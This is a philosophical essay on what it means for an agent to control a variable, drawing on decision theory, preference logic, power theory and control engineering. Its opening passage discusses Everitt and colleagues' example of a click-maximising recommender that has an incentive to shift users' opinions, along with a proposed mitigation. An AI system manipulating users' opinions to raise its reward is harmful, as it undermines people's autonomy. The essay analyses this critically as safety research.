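An instrumental control incentive doesn't imply the action condition either. Ann has the incentive with the original host even though she can't change the colour on the evenings when he ignores notes.

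Everitt and colleagues developed the third notion to analyse artificial agents. In their example, a system chooses which posts to show a user, and its objective is to get clicks. The posts may change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. To remove it, they propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing the opinions does not increase its reward.

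Removing the incentive to change the user's opinions doesn't remove the causal path from posts to opinions. If every available post is polarising, the user will become more polarised whatever the objective is.

The problem gets worse if the opinions are closely tied to something else that still counts towards the reward. Suppose the posts that shift a user's opinions also teach the user about a subject, and the two changes always come together. The training data then doesn't show which change produced the extra clicks. If the prediction model learns to predict those clicks from the user's knowledge instead of their opinions, holding the opinions at their original values makes little difference to its predictions, and the system will choose much the same posts as before.

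Everitt and colleagues accept the first point, stating that the definition leaves out side effects, even ones that every optimal policy produces. They call the incentive "instrumental" because it concerns controlling X as a means to utility. They also warn that the click predictor must estimate what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. This would help with the second problem to the extent that single posts don't change opinions and knowledge together. In any case, the lack of an incentive to control a variable is poor evidence that an agent has no influence over it.

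### What would have happened

The action condition concerns what X would be if the agent took actions that it may never take. It assumes that there is a fact of the matter about this, and philosophers who work on decision theory disagree about the extent to which there is.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sorts the main theories by what they assume. The earliest, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assume that every available act would have a definite outcome. David Lewis rejected this and assumed only that there is a definite chance of each outcome. James Joyce doubts even that. He thinks, for example, that if you had had one more child than you ever will, the facts don't settle the chance that she would have become a dentist.

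Gallow gives an example of what goes wrong when we apply the earliest theory where its assumption fails. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100, but suppose there is no fact about which you would lose. The theory multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that it *would* result. Both probabilities are zero, so the theory assigns this terrible bet a value of zero and permits you to buy it.

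A structural causal model matches the earliest theories, because its equations always give exactly one value once the background conditions are fixed. To model the host who draws a bottle blindly, we would add a background condition specifying which bottle his hand would find. In a state where that bottle is white, Ann could have had white by writing to him. If no fact settles which bottle he would have found, there is no such state.

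So the state-by-state condition can give different verdicts depending on who is right. The uniform condition is safer because no note secures white in every state that counts, whether or not there is a fact about the bottle.

A second question is what to hold fixed when we imagine a different action. Schwarz describes Jack, who could take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. When we evaluate an option, we reason forward to its results, not backward to what might have led to it. Schwarz finds this puzzling because it treats choices as uncaused interventions, though we know that choices have causes.

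Gallow makes the same distinction with Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. You took both and got $1,000. Many people can hear "if you had taken one box, you would have got a million" as true, since the predictor would have foreseen your choice. This is a *backtracking* counterfactual. They can also hear "if you had taken one box, you would have got nothing" as true, since the closed box was already empty. This is a *causal* counterfactual, which holds fixed everything except your choice and whatever it causally influences.

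Gallow holds that causal counterfactuals show what is under an agent's control. He distinguishes causal influence from one event causing another, a difference also seen in the example of the host who would have picked red himself. If your rock breaks a window that mine was about to break anyway, your throw caused the breaking, but you had no influence over *whether* the window broke, and so no control over it. Influence is a relation between variables, which we describe with "whether", "when" or "how".

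Gallow says you have control over whether something is true if and only if your choice influences whether it is true. The action condition gives the same result as his view for the window, but is stricter for the blindly drawn bottle. On Lewis's view of influence, raising the chance of something is enough to influence it, so Ann would have control over whether the wine was white. Under the action condition she would not, because she could not secure that outcome.

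Reading the condition causally also makes it partly circular. If causal counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent does not causally influence, we must know what she influences before we can use them. We can still define control this way if we already have an account of causation, but the definition cannot provide that account.

This matters when the laws of nature are deterministic. If Ann had asked for the other colour, either the distant past or the laws would have had to be different. Some philosophers say the past would have differed, in microscopic ways that showed up only at the moment of choice. Some of them accept that we therefore have a slight influence over the past. Even so, Ann could not pick out a particular microscopic arrangement of the early universe and bring it about, but she could settle whether the arrangement was one that led to a request for white by asking for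 white or for red. Gallow avoids this result by denying that, on the causal reading, either the past or the laws would have been different.

The hardest case for the causal reading involves two copies of the same deterministic program, running in rooms far apart with exactly the same inputs. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. If one copy wanted "white" to appear on the distant board, it could write "white" on its own board and rely on the other copy to do the same. Some decision theorists conclude that each copy controls what the other writes, although no signal passes between them.

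The shared program and inputs cause both texts, just as Jack's wealth would cause him to hire a limousine, so one could object that this is only correlation. But the cases differ somewhat. Once Jack has checked his bank balance, he learns nothing more about his wealth by hiring the limousine, whereas a copy that knows everything about its program except the answer still learns what is on the other board by deciding what to write. The causal counterfactual, "if this copy had written something else, the other board would have stayed the same", also describes two boards that differ, which the set-up rules out.

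Another reply is that the shared algorithm controls the other board. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer, but neither controls the other, because both displays depend on the arithmetic. On this view, "I control the other board" is true only if "I" refers to the algorithm that both copies run.

A more sceptical reply is that the program, given its inputs, was always going to write "white", so supposing that it wrote "red" introduces a contradiction, from which anything follows. But if Ann's choices are also determined, the same argument would also rule out saying what would have happened had she sent a different note. Causal models avoid this problem by replacing the equation that determines the choice.

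With the twins, though, we could replace either of two equations. We can change what one board says without changing the program, which leaves the other board as it is, or we can change what the program outputs, which changes both boards. The disagreement is about which of these an agent does when it chooses. The definition of control used here follows the causal reading, on which the choice happens in one room, so neither copy controls the other's board. Someone who takes the choice to be the program's output can keep the same action condition and conclude that each copy does control the other's board. On that view, the agent can make both boards show either word, but can't make them show different words.

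## When an agent has preferences over a variable

Ann prefers white wine to red with fish (10 to 4) and red to white with meat (8 to 5). Although she has ranked all four outcomes, she has no overall preference between the wines until the dish is specified, so a host who does whatever guests ask can't yet give her the wine she prefers. She isn't indifferent between the wines either, because the colour matters to her whichever dish arrives.

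### Preferential independence

Decision analysts have a condition for when such questions do have an answer. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, drafted what became a standard textbook on preferences over several features at once. A variable X is *preferentially independent* of Y if the agent ranks the values of X in the same order whatever value Y takes. That is, for all values x and x′ of X and all values y and y′ of Y,

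(x, y) ≽ (x′, y) if and only if (x, y′) ≽ (x′, y′),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Y can also be a group of variables.

Ann's preferences over the wine fail this condition because changing the food reverses them. If meat with red were worth only 4.5 to her, she would prefer white with either dish, and we could state that preference without mentioning the food.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that this kind of independence implies little. Suppose Ann prefers good wine to bad whatever the food, and good food to bad whatever the wine. Then she ranks good food with good wine highest and bad food with bad wine lowest, but we can't tell from this how she ranks good food with bad wine against bad food with good wine.

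Independence is a stronger condition for a group of variables than for a single variable. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) calls the independence of a single variable from the rest a natural assumption in many domains, but notes that for a group, the trade-offs within the group must also stay the same whatever values the other variables take. Ann might always want better wine, better food and a smaller bill, but be willing to pay an extra £20 for a better bottle only when the food is good. Each variable is then independent of the other two, but wine and bill together are not independent of food.

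Preferences also don't carry over from a variable to functions of it, although the ability to choose a value does. Suppose Ann likes rosé best, white second and red third, whatever she eats. She still has no fixed preference about whether the wine is white, because she wants white if the host would otherwise pour red, but not if the host would otherwise pour rosé.

### Gambles and sums

Preferential independence concerns results that are certain. Suppose instead that the wine comes in three grades, and Ann's utilities are:

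| | Plain | Good | Superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Meat | 0 | 8 | 10 |

She ranks the grades in the same order with both dishes. If she is offered a choice between a good wine for certain and a coin toss between a plain wine and a superb one, she should take the toss with fish and refuse it with meat. The toss has an expected utility of 5 with either dish, which is more than the utility of the good wine with fish but less than its utility with meat.

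X is *utility independent* of Y if the agent's ranking of gambles over X is also unaffected by Y. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, derives the form her utility function must then have. Two utility functions rank all gambles over X in the same way only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So changing Y can only stretch and shift the utilities of X:

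u(x, y) = g(y) + h(y)v(x), with h(y) > 0 for every y.

Keeney notes that utility independence implies preferential independence, because a certain result is a gamble with only one possible result. The converse fails, as the example of the three grades of wine shows. But if the variable has only two values and the agent strictly prefers one of them, the agent prefers whichever gamble makes that value more likely, so the two conditions are equivalent.

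An agent who can choose the value of X directly needs only preferential independence to have a preferred value. If her actions merely change the probabilities of three or more values, she may need utility independence as well. Otherwise her preferred action can depend on Y even though her preferred value of X doesn't.

The utility function is *additively separable* if u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y). This is the special case in which h is constant, so the difference in utility between two values of X doesn't depend on Y.

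Suppose someone values a garden by its area, length times width. Length is then utility independent of width, and width is utility independent of length. One gamble gives a 1 × 1 or a 2 × 2 garden with equal probability, for an expected area of 2.5. Another gives a 1 × 2 or a 2 × 1 garden with equal probability, for an expected area of 2. Each length and each width has the same probability in both gambles, so an additive utility function would assign them the same expected utility. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) has an example with the same two expected values, in which health is utility independent of wealth but the preferences are not additive.

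Stronger independence makes preferences easier to describe. According to *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013), if each of n variables is utility independent of the rest, we need one utility function per variable, but the number of constants that combine them grows exponentially with n. With additive independence, n constants are enough.

### The Debreu–Gorman theorem

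An additive function can still rank the gardens by area, provided no chance is involved. The logarithm of the area is the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of the width, and it increases with the area. The economist Gérard Debreu found conditions under which such an additive ranking exists, and W. M. Gorman later showed that a weaker independence condition is enough. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a version that drops one of Debreu's technical requirements. It assumes that:

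- Each variable's possible values form a connected space, such as an interval of numbers.
- At least three of the variables matter to the agent.

A continuous function V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) then represents her preferences if and only if:

- She can compare all combinations of values, and her ranking is transitive.
- Her preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in an outcome doesn't overturn a strict preference.
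- If two outcomes share the value of some variable, replacing that shared value with another leaves their ranking unchanged.

The last condition amounts to preferential independence for every group of variables, since we can replace shared values one at a time.

When only two variables matter, the theorem also requires the *Thomsen condition*. If (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). Any additive function satisfies this, because adding the two equations and cancelling the terms for b and t gives the third.

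Gorman also reduced the number of groups to check. Suppose two groups of variables overlap and neither contains the other. If each is preferentially independent of the remaining variables, then so are their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts together. With food, wine and bill, checking food with wine and food with bill is enough. Keeney proves the same result for utility independence.

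The theorem doesn't apply to the dinner, where each variable has only two values. Wakker notes that for finite sets the exact conditions form an infinite sequence of axioms, with no straightforward test. He also warns that continuity can have empirical consequences when combined with the other conditions, though it looks like a technicality. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, adds that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. In Wakker's version, for instance, the agent must rank every combination of values, including any that could never occur.

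Control requires much less than additivity. For example, a tenant can have a preferred room temperature even if the humidity affects how much she cares about the temperature.

### Other things being equal

In everyday speech, people state preferences over variables without checking for independence. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, price and so on.

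The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built this idea into his logic of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), one of his five principles is *amplification*, under which someone prefers p to q if and only if, for any unrelated r, she prefers p-with-r to q-with-r and p-without-r to q-without-r. Under this principle, with fish as r, Ann prefers neither wine to the other.

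Without such a principle, we might compare outcomes that differ in too many ways. *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) gives the example of someone who would rather lose her umbrella and keep her boots than lose her raincoat and her boots. We can't tell from this that she values the raincoat more than the umbrella, because the boots could account for her preference.

They also describe several ways to turn a ranking of outcomes into a preference between events. One is to say that Ann prefers white if every outcome with white is better than every outcome with red. In this sense she doesn't, because meat with white is worth only 5 and meat with red is worth 8. Another is to say that she prefers white if, for each outcome with red, there is a better one with white. In this sense she does, because fish with white is the best outcome. But she can't get fish by asking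 for white wine when the kitchen sends meat.

Van Benthem and colleagues interpret von Wright's preference as the "every–every" kind. To add "other things being equal", they group outcomes in which the other things are the same and compare outcomes only within a group. If the other thing is food, Ann's outcomes with fish form one group and those with meat form another, and she prefers a different wine in each.

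"Other things being equal" can also mean "other things being normal". Someone who says he prefers red wine, for example, would not choose a poisoned red over a safe white. On this reading, Ann prefers red if the kitchen normally serves meat.

Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* starts from a ranking of complete alternatives and uses a function to select which pairs to compare. A person weakly prefers p to q if, in every selected pair, the alternative representing p is at least as good as the one representing q. Whether Ann prefers white or red can therefore depend on which pairs are selected.

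### Conditioning, averaging and changing the variable

When independence fails, we can *condition* on the other variable. Ann prefers white wine given fish and red given meat. In Boutilier and colleagues' terms, X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z = z if the agent's ranking of X's values does not depend on Y when Z = z. Z can include several variables. In one of their examples, someone prefers a red shirt if his jacket and trousers are the same colour, because a white one would make the outfit too colourless. If they are different colours, he prefers a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy.

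Conditioning requires no probabilities, and it works well if the agent knows the value of Z when she acts. If Ann could see the food before writing, she would know which colour to ask for. But she writes before she sees it, so her conditional preferences alone aren't enough for her to decide what to write.

We can instead *average* over the other variable. If the probability of fish is p, white wine gives Ann an expected utility of 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, and red gives her 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p. She prefers white exactly when p > 1/3, so at p = 1/4 she prefers red.

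Averaging makes Ann's preference over wines depend on her beliefs. If she hears that the kitchen has just bought a salmon, p may rise above 1/3. She would then prefer white, although her utilities for the four outcomes haven't changed. If white were better with both dishes, it would be better on average for every value of p, and the news about the salmon wouldn't affect her preference.

The third approach is to *change the variable*. Let M record whether the wine matches the food, counting white with fish and red with meat as matches. Ann's utilities are now:

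| | Wine matches | Wine clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Meat | 8 | 5 |

She prefers a match with either dish, so M is preferentially independent of the food. Because M has only two values, it is also utility independent of the food. But preferential independence isn't symmetric, and the food is not preferentially independent of M. She prefers fish if the wine matches (10 to 8) and meat if it clashes (5 to 4).

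Controlling the wine's colour is also different from controlling whether it matches the food. If the host follows Ann's notes but she can ask only for a colour, she can guarantee white or red. To guarantee a match, she would have to know the food or be able to write "whatever goes with the food".

We can also describe the four outcomes by the wine and whether it matches:

| | Wine matches | Wine clashes |
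|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 5 |
| Red | 8 | 4 |

White is better in both columns. So if matching is the "other thing" we hold equal, Ann does prefer white, and each variable is now independent of the other. We have changed only our choice of variables, not the outcomes or her utilities.

This answer doesn't help Ann. To change the wine while keeping it matched, we would have to change the food too, and her note doesn't affect the food. When we assess control, we should hold equal the things that would stay the same if the agent changed the variable. We need a causal model to identify them.

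### Learning a value and setting it

Averaging is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a host always matches the wine to the food, and the probability of fish is still one in four. It is then unclear how good white wine is for Ann.

If she *learns* that the wine is white, she can infer that the food is fish, so she expects a utility of 10. If she learns that it is red, she expects meat and a utility of 8, so white is better news.

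If someone *sets* the colour regardless of what the host would have poured, the probability of fish remains one in four. Ann's expected utility is then 6.25 for white and 7 for red, as in the original dinner.

| | Learning: E[U given W = w] | Setting: E[U given do(W = w)] |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 6.25 |
| Red | 8 | 7 |

If Ann controlled the colour, the second column would apply, because her choice would replace the host's rule and she could no longer infer anything about the food from the colour. If she chose white because it is the better news, she would get white with meat on three evenings out of four.

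In this case, Ann would rather not set the colour at all, because if she leaves the host alone, the wine always matches and her expected utility is 8.5. Preferring red to white under do(W) means only that red is the better colour to fix, so she can have that preference and still want someone else to choose.

An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them. She might agree that white is better news than red and still advise Ann to choose red. Suppose Ann can order a colour before she knows anything about the food, and the kitchen ignores her order. Ordering white is then not evidence of fish, although being served white by the matching host is evidence of it. Ann's expected utility is 6.25 conditional on ordering white and 7 conditional on ordering red.

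The theories disagree only when the act is evidence about the food. Suppose a cook who knows Ann predicts her order and is never wrong. He makes fish if he expects her to order white and meat if he expects red, and the food is in the oven before she writes. An evidential theorist tells her to order white, because she can then expect fish and a utility of 10 instead of 8.

On the causal reading, the food is already cooked, so white is better if and only if the probability of fish is greater than 1/3. But the probability of fish is also the probability that Ann will order white. If she expects to order white, she should expect fish and prefer white, and if she expects to order red, she should expect meat and prefer red. Her preference therefore depends on what she expects to order, which is awkward for a definition that relies on her preferences. The evidential reading avoids this problem,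 but only by counting a difference in the food that her order doesn't cause.

The learning reading has a different problem once the agent knows the variable's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which evaluates propositions by conditional expectations, someone who wanted to become wealthy may no longer have that desire once she is wealthy. Similarly, a tenant who is certain that her room is at 20 degrees assigns probability zero to 24, so the usual formula for conditional expected utility gives no value for 24. But if she controls the temperature, we want to say that she still prefers 20 to 24. The setting reading allows this, because do(temperature = 24) has a value even when she is certain that the room is at 20.

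### Preferences over interventions

So far, we have taken the causal model and the probabilities as given. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, start instead with a person's preferences over interventions and ask when those preferences imply a causal model. In their framework, "Ann prefers red" can simply mean that she prefers do(W=red) to do(W=white).

An action can set any variables except the background conditions, or it can set none and leave everything unchanged. Actions can also be conditional, such as "if the food is fish, set the wine to white; otherwise set it to red". The condition refers to the values the variables would have without the intervention, so "if the wine is white, set it to red" makes sense as an instruction to a waiter to swap the bottles.

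We can test what Ann believes about causes by checking whether an extra intervention makes a difference to her. For example, when the food is fish and the host heeds notes, we can ask her to compare setting only the note to "white" with setting both the note to "white" and the wine to white. If she is indifferent, this suggests she thinks the note alone would make the wine white. If the host ignores notes and likes red, she should prefer the action that also sets the wine.

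Halpern and Piermont assume that she can rank all actions, with ties allowed. They then use five axioms, the last three of which rely on this test:

- *Cancellation*: suppose two lists of actions contain the same instructions, the same number of times, in every possible outcome. Then one list can't be at least as good as the other item by item and strictly better somewhere. For example, "always white" and "always red" together give the same instructions as "always match" and "always clash". So if Ann likes "always match" at least as much as "always white", she must like "always red" at least as much as "always clash".
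- *Model uniqueness*: for any setting of the background conditions, at most one outcome matters to her preferences. She therefore has no doubts about the equations themselves.
- *Definiteness*: after any intervention, each remaining variable has some value that she would be indifferent to setting as well.
- *Centeredness*: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- *Recursivity*: no variable affects itself, directly or through others.

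The theorem says that her preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a causal model, a probability p for each setting s of the background conditions, and a utility u for each outcome such that she weakly prefers action A to action B exactly when

Σ p(s) u(outcome of A in s) ≥ Σ p(s) u(outcome of B in s).

More than one causal model may fit an agent's preferences. Ann doesn't care whether her note ends up in the host's bin, so she is indifferent to an extra instruction that puts paper in the bin and to one that keeps it empty. We therefore can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks that sending a note puts paper there. Halpern and Piermont show that her preferences determine the causal model, for background conditions she doesn't dismiss, if and only if a stronger form of definiteness holds: for each intervention and each remaining variable, exactly one value passes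 the test.

Even then, her preferences don't determine her probabilities, because the utilities may depend on the background conditions. Suppose the kitchen's plan is one of these conditions and no available action changes the food. With a one-in-four chance of fish and the original utilities, fixing white is worth 6.25 and fixing red is worth 7. If the chance is instead one in two, the utilities of the fish outcomes are halved and those of the meat outcomes are multiplied by 1.5, white is still worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 7.5 = 6.25 and red is still worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 12 = 7. Every other action on the wine also keeps its value. An observer therefore can't tell from Ann's choices among these actions whether she thinks fish unlikely but cares a lot about which wine she drinks with it, or thinks fish more likely and cares less.

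The theorem also requires each variable to have finitely many values. It covers only a single decision, which may be conditional, so it doesn't cover a plan in which Ann tries one bottle and then orders another. It doesn't allow doubts about the equations, but this is less restrictive than it looks, because if Ann isn't sure whether the host heeds notes, we can make that a background condition, as in the original model of the dinner, and give it a probability.

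The requirement that Ann rank every action is harder to meet. She must compare do(W=white) with do(W=red) even if the host ignores her notes and she has no access to the bottles. Such preferences make sense, since Ann can want the host to serve red even if the host will never listen to her. But someone who sees only her notes will learn very few of these preferences.

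## Dependence on the agent's preferences

Suppose the host follows the instructions in any note, and Ann has written two notes, one asking for white wine and one for red. She has sealed them in identical envelopes and can no longer tell them apart. The wine meets the action condition, because sending one envelope would get her white and sending the other would get her red. But when Ann can't tell which envelope is which, she takes the one on the left, so she would send the same note and get the same wine whichever colour she preferred.

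The uniform condition excludes this case, since neither envelope gets Ann white wine in every state that she cannot rule out. But an agent can meet the uniform condition and still get the wrong wine. Suppose the notes are open and in the host's language, and Ann has learned the words for "red" and "white" the wrong way round. Sending a note always gets her the colour written on it, but if she wanted white, she would send the note for red.

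The table shows which wine she would get.

| | If she preferred white | If she preferred red |
|---|---|---|
| Notes she can read | white | red |
| Sealed notes, with the red one on the left | red | red |
| Words learned the wrong way round | red | white |

Ann controls the wine only in the top row. An agent meets the *preference condition* for a variable X over a range of values R, in a given state, when

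for every value x in R, if the agent preferred X = x to the other values in R, X would be x.

On the definition examined here, an agent controls X over R when she meets this condition and, as before, R has at least two values. The shorter version, that the variable would take different values if the agent preferred different values, is too weak if read literally. Even the Ann who has confused the two words satisfies it, since which wine she gets depends on her preference, though she always gets the wrong one.

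If preferences affect X only through actions, the preference condition implies the action condition. The preference condition requires that X(s, π(x)) = x for every x in R, where π(x) is what the agent would do if she preferred x. So for each value in R there is an action, π(x), that brings it about. The converse fails because the agent may not choose the action that would bring about the value she prefers, even when she has one.

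Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives an example in which only the agent's knowledge changes. A guardian spirit ensures that whenever Master sets out to treat Slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa, so he never gets what he wants. Then Master notices the trick and starts setting out to do the opposite of what he wants. From then on he meets the preference condition, although his options and their effects have not changed.

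Abizadeh regards the results as unintended even after Master has caught on, because Master intends the opposite of what he brings about. One could reply that someone who does a thing to get a certain result intends that result, however odd his method. We can say that Master has gained control without settling this.

### Where the condition comes from

Several writers on power and freedom have stated parts of the condition. *Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman 1972) discusses power over an issue, which can turn out in more than one way. The political scientist Jack Nagel (1975) treated power as a causal relation between someone's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Brian Barry, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, defined it as the ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires". Abizadeh lists Goldman among those who think that power works through actions and Nagel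 among those who think that it implies causation, and he disputes both claims.

Abizadeh takes an agent's power to be her capacity to obtain what she might want, and he proposes two versions of a "welcome test" for it. We test whether she has used her power by asking whether she favoured the outcome, and whether she has that power by asking whether the outcome would occur if she favoured it.

Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar and a thief robs him. His act helped cause the robbery, but he did not use his power to bring it about, because he didn't want it. A police officer trying to catch the thief might take out his wallet in the same way, and he would be using his power to get himself robbed.

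An agent can also have power she does not want. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Abizadeh argues that Mill had this power even if he never used it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to. The preference condition gives the same result, since it depends on what would happen under each preference he might have, not on which one he has.

Abizadeh also requires outcomes to vary systematically with the agent's preferences, because the welcome test, applied to only one outcome, would imply that everyone has power over the sunrise. His example is a water system that needs no maintenance during his lifetime. It gives him the clean water he wants, but he has no power over what it supplies, because the pipes would still carry water if he preferred clean kombucha. The preference condition requires the same variation by applying Abizadeh's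 question to every value in the variable's range.

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) calls this requirement content-independence. Defending the economist Amartya Sen's account of freedom, he argues that a person is free to choose between A and B only if her preference is decisive whichever option she prefers. If getting the option she actually prefers were enough, a prisoner could become free just by coming to like prison. Sen makes the same point against standard consumer theory, in which a set of options is only as valuable as its best member, so removing all the others is no loss.

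Pettit also requires that the person get what she prefers *because* she prefers it. A guest does not meet this requirement if she gets what she prefers only because her taste happens to match the host's.

Pettit then adds to the preference condition a requirement that the agent's choice not depend on someone else's goodwill. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his income on food, teachers, medical care and subsidised helicopters for his poor subjects. They can choose whether to use these things, but only while the ruler is generous, and nothing obliges him to continue. Pettit concludes that they lack the kind of decisive preference that freedom requires, however likely the ruler is to continue. By the same argument, Ann is not free to choose her wine if the host follows her notes only out of kindness.

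This is a plausible requirement for freedom, but it would be too strict for control. Abizadeh points out that even a person's power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to stop her. If any such dependence defeated control, people would control very little. Pettit allows that independence of other people's favour comes in degrees, so he is not committed to that result. But it seems simpler to say that the subjects control whether they ride in the helicopters, and that the ruler controls whether they keep that control.

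### What stays the same when the preference changes

To apply the preference condition, we have to imagine the agent with a different preference over X and say what else changes. One way to change only that preference is to add a bonus to her utility for one value of X:

u′(o) = u(o) + b if X has the value x in outcome o, and u′(o) = u(o) otherwise.

If there are finitely many outcomes, a large enough b makes x better than every other value of X whatever else happens. In the original dinner, where the better wine depends on the dish, a bonus of 4 for white makes white better with both fish (14 to 4) and meat (9 to 8). A bonus of 7 for red makes red better with both fish (11 to 10) and meat (15 to 5). The bonus depends only on the wine, so for a given wine she still ranks the dishes the same way.

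We can therefore ask whether Ann controls the wine even though she currently has no overall preference between white and red. Each preference we imagine her having must make sense without reference to the food.

Her way of making decisions stays the same. In some agents we can separate the utility function from the machinery that searches for options, predicts their results and picks one. If we replace the utility function, the same machinery will arrive at different actions, and may go through different thoughts on the way. If Ann cared a great deal about the wine, she might hold the two sealed envelopes up to a lamp. If that would let her read them, she controls the wine after all.

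This division is harder to make in people because their tastes affect what they learn. Suppose Ann knows the host's word for "white" only because she has been ordering white for years. If she came to prefer red this evening, she would not know what to write. If she had always preferred red, she would have learned the word for "red" instead. Whether the preference condition is met can therefore depend on when we imagine her preference changing. To judge whether she controls the wine this evening, it seems we should imagine a change this evening, since she can't use a word she never learned.

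On the causal reading, we also hold fixed whatever caused Ann's preference. Suppose a doctor has warned Ann and the host against red wine, so she now prefers white and he pours white for everyone. If we imagine that she prefers red and reason backward, we may conclude that the doctor never gave the warning and that the host would have poured red. But if we intervene on her preference alone, the doctor has still given the warning and the host still pours white, so she does not control the colour.

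We can also keep the agent's preference fixed and change what its actions do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation to such changes as the most important feature of goal-directed agents. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If someone replaced the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he could adjust his watering and still have green grass. MacDermott and colleagues also consider interventions on an agent's goals, and call the ability to adapt to these *retargetability*.

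An ordinary thermostat adapts to a new goal but not to a change in what its actions do. It brings the room to whatever temperature the dial is set to, so it meets the preference condition if we count the setting as its preference. But if an electrician swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on whenever the room was too cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the swap, so in a sense the designers and the thermostat together do adapt.

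Conversely, a device that keeps lawns green might adapt to every type of grass but have no setting for brown. We could imagine rebuilding it with a different goal, but it is doubtful that we would still be describing what the original device controls.

Adaptation helps an agent keep control when circumstances change. Before Master noticed the trick, he would have got his way only in a household where his acts had their ordinary effects. After he has learned to check, he can get his way whether or not his acts have those effects.

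Something like a preference is also central to the definition control engineers use. On this definition, a control system measures a variable, compares the measurement with a *reference value*, and acts to reduce the difference despite outside disturbances. An avalanche can flatten a village, but it does not control what happens there, because it would not change course if the village stood a mile to the east. The reference value plays the part of the preference, and we can test how far the system's control extends by changing the reference value and checking whether the variable follows.

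An agent can meet the preference condition without measuring the variable. For example, if the host is reliable, Ann can write one note and never look at her glass. A thermostat has to keep measuring the temperature because it has no advance information about how cold the night will be or who will open a window.

Even a good control system may not give the variable exactly the value it is set to. Suppose a heater supplies heat at nine times the difference between the setting r and the room temperature T, and the room loses heat at a rate equal to T minus the outside temperature T₀. The temperature settles where the two rates are equal:

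9(r − T) = T − T₀, so T = (9r + T₀)/10.

When it is 10 degrees outside, a setting of 20 brings the room to 19 degrees, and a setting of 24 brings it to 22.6. The preference condition fails at both settings, even though the tenant has a lot of control over the temperature. For a variable like temperature, the condition should require only that X come within some stated distance of x.

### When getting one's way has a cost

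Suppose Ann prefers white wine to red by 2 units of utility, but writing a note lowers her utility by 3. The host pours the wine she asks for in a note, or red if he receives none. If she asks for white, her utility is 2 − 3 = −1. If she doesn't write, she gets red and her utility is 0. So she doesn't write and drinks red, although she prefers white and could have had it.

Whether she controls the wine depends on how strong a preference we have in mind:

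| Ann's preference | What she does | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| White by 5 | writes | white |
| White by 2 | stays silent | red |
| Red by any amount | stays silent | red |

Requiring the preference condition to hold for preferences of every strength would mean that Ann does not control the wine, but it would also mean that hardly anyone controls anything, because nearly everything people do takes some effort. For example, if a tenant has to get out of her chair to turn the dial, some preferences for a warmer room are too weak to make her do it, so she would not control the temperature.

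We could instead require only that *some* preference for each value be strong enough for the agent to bring it about. Ann then controls the wine, but she would still control it if sending a note would get her fired. If she knows what each action does and only the downsides of acting could deter her, the preference condition also adds nothing to the action condition, because she would bring about any value she could reach if she wanted it badly enough.

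A third answer is to include the cost in the measure of control. The economist John Harsanyi did this for power, by treating what it costs a person to exert influence as one dimension of her power. On this measure, Ann controls the wine at a cost of 3, because she gets white only if she prefers it by more than 3. She already prefers it by 2, so any bonus above 1 would make her write. Pettit similarly says that decisive preferences come in degrees, depending on how easily the agent can get each option, and that how much difficulty is compatible with freedom is a matter of judgement or stipulation.

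The third answer seems best. It explains why the other two are tempting, since Ann can get white but won't bother for a small gain. It also lets us compare her with a guest who can get white by raising an eyebrow. Both can get either colour, but the other guest can do so with less effort.

Abizadeh suggests a different way to describe the case. The preferences in his tests are *total* preferences, which take every relevant consideration into account. Someone may prefer vanilla sorbet to chocolate by taste but prefer chocolate overall after learning of a reason not to have vanilla. Similarly, Ann prefers white by taste, but overall she prefers red without a note to white with one. So she gets what she prefers, and if she had preferred white with a note, she would have got that too.

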